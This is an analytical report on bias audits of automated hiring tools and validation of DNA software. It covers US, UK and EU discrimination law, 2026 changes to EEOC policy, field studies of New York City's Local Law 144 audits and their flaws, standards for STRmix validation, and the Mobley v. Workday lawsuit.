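Vendors have built American assumptions into products they sell abroad. In *What does it mean to 'solve' the problem of discrimination in hiring?*, Sánchez-Monedero, Dencik and Edwards (2020) examined three systems used in the UK: the American HireVue and Pymetrics, and the British Applied. They chose products whose makers claimed to tackle bias and had published enough to check. They studied white papers, patents, marketing, recorded seminars and, in one case, source code. They had no access to the trained models or the data, so their findings concern how the companies understood discrimination, not how the tools treated real applicants.

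Pymetrics scored candidates on games and compared their results with those of an employer's best current workers. Its patent reported tests for differences by age, gender and ethnicity, using data from several customers. Scores on some games differed by age and gender, but the company found no statistically significant difference in the final score. A test can also find no significant difference because the sample is too small to reveal one. Pymetrics also released audit-AI, a program that checks results against the four-fifths rule.

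Sánchez-Monedero and colleagues illustrate the check with 1,000 hired candidates, 350 from group A, 320 from B and 330 from C. They divide 320 by 350, get 0.91 and conclude that the procedure meets the legal requirements of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). But the rule compares selection rates, and these figures are only the numbers of people hired. If 700 people from A and 1,600 from B had applied, the selection rates would be 50% and 20%, and the ratio would be 0.40.

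HireVue scored video interviews and games using candidates' answers, voices and images. It measured bias by comparing group selection rates, as the EEOC does, and one of its two remedies was to remove indicators that had an adverse impact on a protected group. Applied instead left the evaluation of candidates to people and helped them find and reduce bias.

British law has no four-fifths rule. Under the Equality Act 2010, an employer discriminates indirectly if it applies a provision, criterion or practice that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer can show that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. A tribunal decides on the facts whether a disadvantage is large enough, so a ratio of 0.85 gives no immunity. *Essop v Home Office* (2017) concerned a promotion test that ethnic-minority and older civil servants passed at lower rates. The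 UK Supreme Court held that the claimants did not have to explain why the test disadvantaged their groups. An employer with an opaque scoring tool therefore can't defeat a claim by arguing that nobody knows what caused the gap.

The three legal systems compare as follows.

| | US (Title VII) | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical threshold | None in the statute; four-fifths in agency guidelines | None | None |
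| What the employer must show | Job-related and consistent with business necessity | Proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim | Appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim |
| Less harmful alternatives | The applicant must identify one | Part of the employer's justification | Part of the employer's justification |
| Favoring a disadvantaged group in selection | No adjustment of test scores or cutoffs by group | Only between equally qualified candidates, case by case | For women, only between equally qualified candidates, after individual assessment |

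Under the rules in the row on alternatives, an American applicant who cannot propose a better tool loses at step three. In Britain or the EU, the employer has to justify its choice, and a tribunal may ask whether it looked for anything less harmful. A vendor's file on its American audits might contain no record of such a search.

Data-protection law adds duties that a selection-rate test does not check. Sánchez-Monedero and colleagues stress that people in the EU and the UK have rights over their personal data, including rights to transparency, which American law does not provide in all cases. They worry that imported tools may leave people unable to exercise these rights. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since relaxed the British rule on fully automated decisions, but an applicant can still contest such a decision and obtain human review. Ethnicity is also among the most strictly protected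 categories of data in the EU and the UK, so a vendor needs a specific legal ground even to collect the figures for an impact ratio.

### Whether EU law permits equal outcomes by design

Some scholars argue that a tool designed to produce equal selection rates is itself unlawful in the EU. *Why Fair Automated Hiring Systems Breach EU Non-Discrimination Law* (Poe, 2023) bases this argument on four judgments of the EU's Court of Justice about preferences for women in public employment.

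*Kalanke* (1995) concerned a job as section manager in the parks department of Bremen, Germany. A conciliation board found the two finalists, a man and a woman, equally qualified, and a Bremen law automatically gave the woman priority because women were underrepresented. The Court rejected this "absolute and unconditional" priority, reasoning that it imposed equal representation when the directive allowed only measures to promote equal opportunity.

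In *Marschall* (1997), a German state gave women the same kind of priority for promotion to certain teaching posts, unless an individual man had qualities that tilted the balance in his favor. The Court accepted the rule, provided that every candidate received an objective individual assessment. It reasoned that, because of stereotypes, employers tend to promote men over equally qualified women, so equal qualifications do not mean equal chances.

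*Badeck* (2000) dealt with earlier stages of a career. The Court allowed a German state to take two measures that did not determine who got the job. The state could reserve training places for women, and it could guarantee interviews to women who met all the conditions for a post in fields where women were underrepresented.

*Abrahamsson* (2000) concerned a professorship at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. After the selection board's first choice withdrew, the university passed over the man ranked second and appointed the woman ranked third, saying that the difference in merit was small. The Court held that an employer may not prefer a sufficiently qualified woman to a better-qualified man, even when the gap is narrow.

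Poe argues from these judgments that equal treatment is an individual right, so courts read exceptions to it strictly. A tool that must select equal shares of men and women, whatever their qualifications, will prefer some less-qualified people to better-qualified ones whenever the groups' base rates differ. It does so automatically, without the individual assessment that made the rule in *Marschall* lawful. Poe concludes that the tool discriminates directly against the people it passes over. Poe also argues that indirect discrimination law does not require equal shares, because an employer may keep a criterion that disadvantages a group if the criterion is appropriate and necessary for a legitimate aim.

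The argument is strong against a tool that enforces strict equality in final appointments, but weaker against most of what hiring software does, for three reasons.

Screening tools usually decide who gets an interview, and *Badeck* permitted a preference at that stage for women who met the conditions of the post. But *Badeck* is an imperfect precedent for software because the preference there came from a state's legislation, and the EU directives give member states the power to adopt such measures. A vendor acting on its own initiative would presumably need a national law allowing such a preference.

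The method of correction also matters. Poe considers it a lawful soft measure to voluntarily remove neutral criteria that may cause disparate impacts. HireVue's removal of indicators with an adverse impact looks much like this, at least when the indicators contribute little to predicting performance. Separate cutoffs for men and women are much harder to defend. Training a model to keep selection rates similar across groups while it learns to predict performance falls between these two methods. Poe objects to it if it overrides real differences in qualifications.

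Most importantly, the argument holds only if the tool's records measure qualifications accurately. Poe treats a model's accuracy as a measure of its objectivity, but a model can match prejudiced records perfectly. If past managers underrated women, corrected scores could be closer to the candidates' actual merits, and the reasoning in *Marschall* about stereotypes would support the correction. An employer relying on this argument would need evidence that its records were biased, because unequal selection rates alone could reflect either biased records or real differences in qualifications.

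Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Poe in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (2021). They read EU non-discrimination law as aiming at substantive equality, which means helping to remove existing disadvantage as well as not adding to it. Many fairness metrics, such as equal error rates, treat past decisions as correct and so preserve any bias in them. They argue that using these metrics therefore needs a legal justification. Their argument gives a regulator good reason to look at unequal outcomes, but it doesn't overturn *Kalanke* or *Abrahamsson*, and an employer could not safely rely on it to prefer the less qualified of two candidates.

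None of the four judgments involved software, and all concerned sex. Poe acknowledges that scholars disagree on whether the Court would treat preferences by ethnicity the same way. A vendor that advertises equal selection rates in Europe is therefore relying on an unsettled point of law. A rejected candidate might complain about the same equal rates that an American audit confirms.

### A federal benchmark on its way out

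The American rules are also changing. In June 2026, the EEOC adopted an enforcement plan that gives disparate-impact claims the lowest possible priority. According to DCI Consulting's *EEOC Revises National Enforcement Plan*, the agency will focus instead on intentional discrimination, explicitly including diversity programs with quotas based on race or sex.

Five days later, on 9 June, the Office of Legal Counsel issued the opinion the EEOC had requested. It concluded that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional because they expose employers to liability for statistical effects alone. The office argued that almost every hiring practice affects some group more than another, so employers who fear lawsuits will make decisions by race to even out the numbers. It cited New Haven's conduct in *Ricci* as an example. To avoid this, it would limit disparate-impact liability to practices that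 reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination.

The office interprets each of the three steps in a way that favors the employer. An applicant must show from the outset that the particular practice, and nothing else, caused the gap. The employer need only show that the practice is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose. The applicant must then prove that an alternative would work equally well, and if the alternative's cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer's judgment prevails.

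This is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*. The office lists aptitude tests and high-school graduation requirements among the practices it presumes to be job-related, but Duke Power lost over a diploma requirement and a general intelligence test. The trial court had found that the company did not intend to discriminate. The office replies that the risk of intentional discrimination was still serious, because Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test requirement on the day Title VII took effect. That account of the company's history is fair, but the Supreme Court based its ruling on the consequences of the requirements and expressly set intent aside.

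Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, defends the older approach. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) argues that disparate impact is one of the few existing ways to hold anyone accountable when AI tools reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer cannot explain. An employer that cannot say what a score measures may also struggle to show that using it is rational under the office's standard, which does not include AI scoring among its examples of presumptively job-related practices.

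Federal agencies have begun to act on the opinion. On 29 June, the EEOC rescinded its separate 1979 guidelines on affirmative action, effective 6 July. Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) warns that employers can no longer defend themselves by showing that they relied on those guidelines in good faith.

The federal government's personnel office, OPM, has removed the reference to the Uniform Guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule, from its regulations for federal hiring. It still requires employment practices to be job-related, professionally developed and based on sound job analysis.

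The EEOC has not yet finished its own rescission of the Uniform Guidelines. The latest reported step is the White House review described by Law360. National Law Review reports that the EEOC's action would not affect how other agencies interpret and apply the Guidelines. The EEOC also plans to stop collecting workforce reports, which the law firm Seyfarth describes as the federal government's most comprehensive source of demographic data on American workers. Without them, researchers and claimants would find it harder to compare one employer's workforce with those of other employers.

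These policies could change the legal significance of a bias audit even if the tool stays the same. Suppose a vendor publishes a report stating that it adjusted its model until every racial group had an impact ratio of at least 0.8. A few years ago, its customers could have shown that report to the EEOC as evidence of good practice. Under the opinion's reasoning, the same statement could be evidence that the vendor changed its model because of race.

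### What remains in force

The DOJ opinion does not bind the courts. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) advises employers that they can still face liability, and SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* quotes a lawyer who notes that private plaintiffs can still bring Title VII claims. The three steps are in the statute, so only Congress can repeal them, although the courts could narrow or strike them down. The ban on adjusting scores is also in the statute. If the EEOC rescinds the Uniform Guidelines, applicants can still prove disparate impact with significance tests, which courts already preferred.

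Age discrimination claims fall under a different statute, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, and the Office of Legal Counsel expressly excluded them from its June opinion. Employers can defend against these claims more easily than against Title VII claims, because they need only show that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age. The lawsuit against Workday over applicants aged 40 and over is an age discrimination case, so the opinion does not address it.

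States have their own discrimination laws, and New York State's can make an employer liable for an AI tool's discriminatory effect. Illinois amended its Human Rights Act, effective January 2026, to forbid employers from using AI in hiring in ways that have a discriminatory effect. New York City's Local Law 144 independently requires auditors to calculate impact ratios, so they will continue to do so even if the federal threshold of 0.8 disappears.

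State disparate-impact laws may not survive indefinitely. The Office of Legal Counsel bases its argument on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, which also binds the states, so employers could try to use the argument against those laws if the Supreme Court accepted it. For now, an employer that recruits nationally may face little risk of a federal enforcement action over a tool's unequal effects but a substantial risk of a private or state claim over the same tool.

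## Field studies of New York's published hiring audits

Legal analysis can establish how much weight a good impact ratio would carry in court, but field studies are needed to find out how many New York employers have published ratios and how carefully auditors calculated them. The city keeps no public register of audits under Local Law 144, so researchers had to search company websites one by one to find them.

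### Few audits, and no way to count violations

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster et al., 2024), 155 Cornell University students acted as job seekers. In October and November 2023, about four months after enforcement began, they searched the websites and the LinkedIn and Indeed profiles of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notice sent only to applicants. The employers came mainly from a list of companies that had hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leans toward professional jobs.

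Eighteen of the 391 employers (5%) had posted an audit, and 13 (3%) had posted the notice telling candidates that a tool would assess them. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 (5%) had posted an audit and 12 (4%) had posted a notice.

A missing audit does not prove a violation. In practice, the employer judges whether a tool weighs heavily enough in its decisions for Local Law 144 to apply. Two employers could use the same software, and only the one that gave its score more weight than any other factor would need an audit. Wright and colleagues list seven reasons a search might find nothing. The employer may use no such tool, may not know about the law, may have decided that its tool falls outside it, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have withheld a finished audit, sent its notices by email or post, or put the documents where hardly anyone would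 find them. Only some of these are violations, and an outsider can't tell which applies. Researchers can therefore count the employers that comply but not those that don't, which the study calls "null compliance".

The researchers also had Consumer Reports email the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Two others supplied audits that the students had missed. One company said it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) describes other employers that avoided the tools even though the city was not enforcing the law.

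Gerchick and colleagues searched for much longer, and by early November 2024 they had found 44 reports on the websites of 31 employers and vendors. The reports contained 116 audits, each covering one tool for one type of job. These included audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. An industry survey had found, however, that more than 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, which often includes automated screening.

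Some employers also replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, and one report disappeared before the researchers had saved a copy. They found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although employers are not allowed to keep using a tool for more than a year after its last audit. Some of the other employers may have stopped using their tools. A few of the newer reports appeared to use data from the same period as the audits they replaced.

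Employers also have a reason to hide bad results. The fine for not posting an audit is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a published ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected applicant bring a more expensive lawsuit. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that took down an audit showing ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though they could not determine why. Several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

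Even moderately selective publication would distort the public record. If half of 100 audited tools had a low ratio, and 80% of employers with good results published them but only 20% of the rest did, the public would see 40 good audits and 10 bad ones.

### What the ratios showed

In 53% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. Wright and colleagues, by contrast, found only nine ratios below 0.8 among the 386 in their 13 distinct reports, or about 2%. (Their paper also gives the share above 0.8 as 96%, which does not match that count.)

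These findings are closer than they look because one is a count of audits and the other is a count of ratios. A complete audit has 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for combinations of the two. If each ratio had an independent 3% chance of falling below 0.8, about half of all audits would contain at least one that did.

All the low ratios in the larger collection came from comparisons by race and ethnicity or by race and sex together, not by sex alone. Gerchick and colleagues treated each audit's breakdowns by sex, by race and by the combination as separate sets of results, and 23% of these sets included a low ratio. In 41% of the sets with a low ratio, the tool favored White applicants over a non-White group by more than the four-fifths rule allows. The rest had no clear pattern.

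The half of audited tools with low ratios do not necessarily discriminate unlawfully, because a low ratio for a small group may be due to chance, and an employer may be able to justify one that isn't. Tools in the other half may still violate other laws. To find out how often audited tools broke federal discrimination law, researchers would need each employer's applicant records (including ages), the cutoffs it used, and any evidence that scores predict job performance. The published summaries rarely include more than the figures Local Law 144 requires. They can show roughly how often published audits pass the four-fifths test, but not how often tools that break another law pass it, which researchers would need to know to estimate how much assurance a pass provides.

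The summaries are also unreliable on what they do cover. In 54% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest group's rate, as the rules require. DCI Consulting Group did most of these audits, and its method of combining data sometimes used a group other than the most selected one as the benchmark. In another audit, the auditor apparently ignored groups below 2% of the data when choosing the benchmark.

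The choice of benchmark can turn a failure into a pass, so ratios from two audits may not be comparable if their denominators are defined differently.

In some audit tables, a group's selection rate did not equal the number selected divided by the number who applied. In 86% of audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date when the employer first used the tool, although the law requires it. In 62%, they could not find which jobs the tool was used for. In the audits that Wright and colleagues read, employers had omitted 20% of the impact ratios under the exemption for groups that make up less than 2% of the data. Most of the omitted ratios were for Indigenous groups.

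### Applicants of unknown race or sex

An auditor can calculate ratios only for applicants whose race or sex is on record. In 83% of the audits, some applicants were left out because this information was missing, and in several the applicants left out far outnumbered those included. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much these people could change each ratio, using limits on a group's selection rate:

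selected ÷ (applied + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + x) ÷ (applied + x)

Here "selected" and "applied" count the group's known members, and x is the number of applicants whose group is unknown. Both limits assume that all x applicants belong to the group, but the lower limit assumes that the tool rejected them all and the upper limit assumes that it selected them all. Dividing each limit by the selection rate of the most selected group gives the range for the impact ratio.

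If a tool selects 100 of 200 men and 90 of 200 women, its published ratio is 0.90, but that figure would exclude another 40 people it assessed whose sex is unknown. If all 40 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 90 ÷ 240 = 37.5%, and the ratio would be 0.75. If it selected all 40 women, the rate would be 130 ÷ 240 = 54%, and the ratio would be 1.08. A tool with a published ratio of 0.90 could therefore fail the four-fifths rule.

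On this assumption, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is extreme, because the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. The assumption affects the smallest groups most. If an audit lists five Native Hawaiian applicants, three of whom were selected, and 40 unknown people are added to that group, its selection rate could be anywhere from 7% to 96%.

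They also tried assuming that the unknown applicants were split among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones. Half of the 40 would then be women. If the tool rejected all 20, the women's rate would be 90 ÷ 220 = 41%, and the ratio would be 0.82, which still passes. Under this assumption, the share of ratios that could be below 0.8 falls from 70% to 28%.

With proportional shares, the lower limit has a simple form:

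lowest possible ratio = reported ratio ÷ (1 + unknown applicants ÷ known applicants)

If there are a tenth as many unknown applicants as known ones, the true ratio could be below 0.8 only if the reported ratio is below 0.88. With equal numbers of each, the true ratio could be 0.50 even if the reported ratio is 1.00.

Both percentages assume that the tool rejected every unknown member of the group, so neither estimates how many ratios were actually below 0.8. The calculation also keeps the benchmark group's rate fixed, so 28% is not the most that proportional shares allow. If the tool had rejected the 20 unknown women and selected the 20 unknown men, the men's rate would have risen to 55%, and the ratio would have been 0.75. Gerchick and colleagues preferred the wider limits partly because earlier research suggests that applicants with missing data are unlikely to resemble the rest.

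### Test data, pooled data and identical results

Three-quarters of the 44 reports used historical data, meaning records from real use of the tool. Another 16% used test data, which the city allows when there isn't enough historical data for a statistically significant audit. Gerchick and colleagues could not tell which kind the remaining 9% used. Besides the audits with randomly generated scores, they found one whose test data gave every group the same selection rate, a result that reflects how someone built the test data more than how the tool treats applicants.

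Auditors could pool historical data from several employers. Readers of an employer's audit often could not tell how much of the data, if any, came from that employer.

JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had all posted audits of tools made by HireVue, and some of the results appeared to come from the same underlying calculations. For example, part of Pfizer's 2023 comparison by gender matched one that Burlington had posted for interns and new graduates. Gerchick and colleagues call such results "silent duplicates" because readers can't tell from the reports that another company has posted the same figures. DCI Consulting Group conducted all the audits that contained silent duplicates, and all but one of those audits described HireVue tools.

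Duplicates do not show that anyone broke the rules, because legal pooling could produce them and the researchers could not determine the cause in every case. But an applicant who sees good results from four employers could reasonably take them as four separate pieces of evidence, when they may be closer to one. The duplicates also mean the 116 audits contain fewer than 116 independent tests, so percentages based on them give extra weight to the tools and the auditor that appear most often.

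### What auditors could not get

Between July and December 2023, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked on or around these audits (*Auditing Work*, 2024). They had invited 42, and some known auditors declined. The interviews therefore can't establish how common any practice was, but they do explain some of the defects in the published reports.

The interviewees did not agree on what an auditor is. Some prepared companies for an audit, some calculated the ratios and wrote the report, some advised on how to reduce bias, and some certified that another auditor had done the work properly. Several combined these roles. Some thought they could advise a client and still be independent, while others disagreed and refused to call themselves auditors. The researchers also heard of companies that had one of their own departments perform the audit, arguing that it was independent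 of the department using the tool.

Access to data was the main practical obstacle. The law makes the employer responsible for the audit, but the vendor often holds the records, and the law does not require the vendor to release them. Two interviewees said non-disclosure agreements between clients and vendors had blocked access to data they needed. Another described having to be "kind of aggressive with the vendor" to get it.

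Once auditors had the data, they had wide discretion over how to use it. One said that the city's guidance barely covered how to choose a sample, so an auditor acting in bad faith "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". This auditor said they would never do this, but a reader of the report could not check.

Some auditors filled in missing demographic data by guessing race or sex from applicants' names, which the city's rules prohibit. One client had no gender data and assumed an even split because the national population is about half male and half female.

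Guessing applicants' demographic groups tends to hide disparities. If a tool selects 50% of one group and 30% of another of equal size, the true ratio is 0.60. If the guesses mislabel 30% of each group at random, the recorded selection rates become 44% and 36%, and the ratio rises to 0.82, so a failing tool would pass because of labeling errors. If someone assigned sex purely at random, the ratio would tend toward 1 however biased the tool was.

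The interviews also gave some support to the law's defenders. One auditor said the work had made clients document their systems and think about responsible use of AI. Another compared the law to the first pancake, which usually turns out badly but makes the later ones better. Auditors have a commercial interest in more auditing, but most of those interviewed were also willing to criticize the law. The benefits they described are plausible, but they are changes in how companies work and do not make a published ratio more accurate.

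### How companies describe the results and how readers take them

Vendors and auditors often described these results in terms that the data could not support. One audit that used only test data came with a dashboard that colored results green, yellow or red, and every result was green. Another vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". The public version of that audit did not give the number of applicants in each group.

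One auditor reported whether each tool had "passed" various standards, even in audits that lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no recorded failures in this auditor's published audits. Clients that failed may have kept their reports private, so the auditor's standards could be stricter than they look. A buyer who sees only the published reports can't tell whether the auditor is strict or passes every client.

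The law requires only that a calculation be made and published, but journalists had also led the public to expect more. Gerchick and colleagues note that when the law took effect in 2023, news outlets said companies would have to prove that their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist".

In the Cornell study, students often ran out of time without finding the documents, after clicking through 17 pages on average in search of a notice and 19 in search of an audit. They also confused bias audits with privacy notices, diversity reports and pay audits. Of the documents they thought might be bias audits, only 31% were. Wright and colleagues judged that none of the reports explained enough for a job seeker to make an informed decision. The law does not require a report to explain that a lower ratio means a larger disparity.

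The three studies cover finding and recognizing an audit. None tested what applicants or corporate buyers conclude from the word "passed", so they don't show how many readers it misleads. The closest research that Wright and colleagues cite found that equal-opportunity statements in job advertisements can reduce applications from minority job seekers. A label meant to reassure applicants may not do so.

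The evidence on corporate buyers is anecdotal. One auditor told Groves and colleagues about clients that collected no data on ethnicity or gender and therefore concluded that their tools could not be biased. People who reason that way would probably also read too much into a vendor's claim that its tool passed an audit.

### What the city checked, and what followed

In December 2025, the State Comptroller published a review of the city's enforcement during the law's first two years. The review tested how the enforcing department handled complaints and how well it judged published audits.

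According to DLA Piper, 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to 311, the city's telephone line for complaints and information, never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. A low number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were complying, particularly because applicants may not know that a tool assessed them.

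The department had also reviewed the audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. DLA Piper adds that the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

The difference between one and 17 suggests that an audit could pass official review with faults that a closer reader would notice, but the 17 are only potential violations. The 32 companies also came from lists by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, so all of them had published something, and the comparison doesn't cover employers that posted nothing.

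Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, the firm behind the silent duplicates and a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected, so they have a stake in how the city judges audits. They still criticize the department. Wright and colleagues say that the department cannot investigate on its own initiative, but Timko and Schmidt report that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely used it.

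The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and promised better handling of complaints, closer reviews of audits and checks on whether employers renew them each year. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for detecting violations without a complaint, or to commit to fully investigating the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

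Samuel Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner of the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection in January 2026, when Mayor Zohran Mamdani took office. The department's first priorities under Levine were hidden fees and subscription traps, according to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership*. The department has also pursued employment agencies that charge job seekers illegal advance fees. One of them, CMP Employment Agency, must pay about $2.3 million in penalties and $980,000 in restitution, according to the department.

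The city has since paid more attention to hiring tools. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment decision tools affect employees. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October that Levine had outlined an AI strategy in the fall that emphasizes enforcing existing laws. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, says the department has a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. A brief search of public reports in early December 2026 found no penalty under Local Law 144 that year, although the city may have settled cases or sent warnings without announcing them.

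## Case studies: audits and standards offered as proof in court

An opposing lawyer has good reason to scrutinize an audit that a busy city inspector might accept after a quick reading, provided the court lets the lawyer see it. In American criminal trials, prosecutors have cited a laboratory's compliance with a testing standard as a reason to trust DNA software. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants are suing a vendor that advertises its bias testing but does not have to show them the results.

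### What DNA software calculates

A swab from a crime scene may contain DNA from several people in small and unequal amounts. American laboratories increasingly use probabilistic genotyping software to interpret such mixtures. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examines how laboratories test these programs. The makers of STRmix, one of the two leading programs, say that 91 US laboratories use it and that it has been used in more than 690,000 criminal cases worldwide.

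An analyst enters the DNA profile from the crime scene, the suspect's profile and an estimate of how many people contributed to the mixture. For three contributors, the software might calculate:

likelihood ratio = probability of the DNA results if the suspect and two unknown people contributed ÷ probability of the same results if three unknown people contributed

A ratio of 10,000 means that the results are 10,000 times as probable if the suspect contributed as they are if the suspect did not. It does not mean that the odds are 10,000 to 1 that the suspect contributed. If a million people were equally likely to be a contributor before the test, the suspect's odds rise from about 1 in a million to about 1 in 100.

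The software's ratio can wrongly favor the conclusion that a person contributed to the sample (a false positive) or that they did not (a false negative). Both errors depend heavily on the sample. Mixtures are harder to interpret when they contain more people or less DNA, and relatives are easier to confuse because their profiles are similar.

A laboratory must therefore run its own tests of the software before using it in criminal cases. One goal is to establish an operational range, meaning the kinds of sample on which the laboratory has shown that the software performs acceptably. Jin and colleagues treat these tests, called internal validation studies, as audits.

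### From compliance to admissible evidence

In 2020, the standards board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences published ASB 018, a standard for validating probabilistic genotyping software, which is used to interpret DNA evidence. A laboratory's validation study must address the software's accuracy, sensitivity (detecting people who contributed), specificity (excluding people who did not) and precision (giving similar results when run again). The study must also include samples that represent the laboratory's intended casework, evaluate the inputs that analysts choose, and consider what happens when they misjudge the number of contributors.

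Before a jury hears DNA evidence, a judge may hold a hearing on whether it is reliable enough to admit. Under the Daubert standard, which all federal courts apply, one factor is whether standards control how the technique operates. In *U.S. v. Anderson*, the court found that the DNA software complied with ASB 018 and another forensic body's guidelines, and concluded that this factor "weighs in favor of admissibility".

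Compliance is one of several things a judge considers, and it shows only that the laboratory did the testing the standard requires. For the ratio in a particular trial to be reliable, the standard must also demand enough testing, the software must have performed well, and the sample in the case must resemble the samples tested.

### Five compliant audits

Jin and colleagues checked how much testing ASB 018 requires. They found five audit reports on STRmix, totaling more than 280 pages, in a voluntary public repository. Two came from New York City's laboratory and one each from Colorado, Palm Beach County and Maryland. The researchers listed everything a laboratory "shall" do under the standard and looked in each report for a passage that could satisfy each item. They chose the most permissive reading wherever the wording was ambiguous, and on that basis all five audits complied.

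They then labeled passages in the standard and its official factsheet by theme to work out its aims at five stages of an audit. They did the same with the reports to find practices that fell short of those aims, and went back to the standard for the wording that had allowed them. They found gaps at every stage:

| Stage | Aim of the standard | Practice in one or more compliant audits | Wording that allowed it |
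|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Test the software together with its user | Gave the software the true number of contributors | Defines the system as "software, or software and hardware" |
| Criteria | Set specifications in advance | Called results "high" or "as expected" | Requires studies only to "address" accuracy and the other properties |
| Measurement | Test repeatedly on enough samples | Tested precision on a single four-person mixture | Requires "sufficient" studies without defining the word |
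| Judgment | Set limits on which samples the software may analyze | Set no such limits | Does not define "limitations" or require a list of them |
| Reporting | Let outsiders check the work | Described samples only as "varying" | Uses "it is incumbent upon" instead of "shall" |

The gap in scope matters most for a defendant. In real cases nobody knows the true number of contributors, so the analyst estimates it. The Palm Beach and Maryland audits gave the software the correct number instead. One of New York's audits did use analysts' estimates. The analysts underestimated the number for 25 of 40 five-person mixtures, and several false negatives followed.

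Suppose the software misses 2% of true contributors when the analyst estimates the number of contributors correctly, and 20% when the estimate is wrong. An audit that always supplies the correct number would find an error rate of 2%. If analysts were wrong as often as New York's were with five-person mixtures, the actual rate would be about 13%. The 2% and 20% are hypothetical, and measuring the real rates would require an audit that includes the analysts' estimates.

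The New York laboratory also wrote that a "trained analyst" would notice certain false results and rerun the software, but did not test whether analysts would. In Colorado, the company that gave the laboratory the audit summary and data also held the copyright on the report, which suggests that the software's developers did at least part of the work.

If a laboratory doesn't set criteria in advance, it can count almost any result as a success. Maryland's tests found false positive rates as high as 1.3% and false negative rates as high as 16%, and the laboratory concluded that the software performed as expected. Prosecutors and defense lawyers might disagree about whether those rates are acceptable, but the laboratory had not specified what rate would count as a failure. None of the five reports described an observed error as unacceptable.

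The study has limits. Its permissive reading shows what the standard could allow, but an accreditation body might be stricter. Only the Maryland report claims to comply with ASB 018, and three of the others predate the standard. Those three could comply anyway, which suggests that the standard asked for little beyond existing practice. Five reports are also a small sample for a program with 91 US laboratories. Two of the researchers often testify as experts in cases involving such software, so they have a professional stake in the subject. The study does not establish that STRmix gave a wrong answer in any trial.

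### When courts looked at the tested range

Some federal courts have gone beyond the question of compliance and compared the sample in the case with the range that the laboratory had validated. In *U.S. v. Ortiz* and *U.S. v. Johnston*, the sample fell outside that range, and the courts excluded the software's results. In *U.S. v. Lewis*, the court made a similar comparison, then admitted some results and excluded others.

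These rulings depended on having a tested range to compare the sample with. None of the five audits that Jin and colleagues read used the software's failures to restrict the kinds of sample it could analyze. If a laboratory tests mixtures of up to five people and describes them only as "varying", a defense lawyer will struggle to show that a degraded four-person sample lies outside what the laboratory tested. A vague report can therefore be harder to challenge than a precise one, although it gives less evidence of reliability.

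### The claims against Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He alleged that employers using its software had rejected him for more than 100 jobs, and that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination and his argument that Workday was an employment agency, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. She let the disparate-impact claims proceed, citing the number of rejections and the timing of some, which arrived outside business hours or within an hour of his application.

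The judge was deciding only whether the allegations were plausible. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) cites figures that the plaintiffs took from a Workday witness: more than 356 million applications through its recruiting software in 2024 and more than 27 million job offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application independently had that chance, about one in 2,700 sets of 100 applications would bring only rejections. But applicants and jobs differ, and with so many applications, some people will be rejected 100 times in a row without any discrimination, so only a comparison of groups can show whether the tools discriminate.

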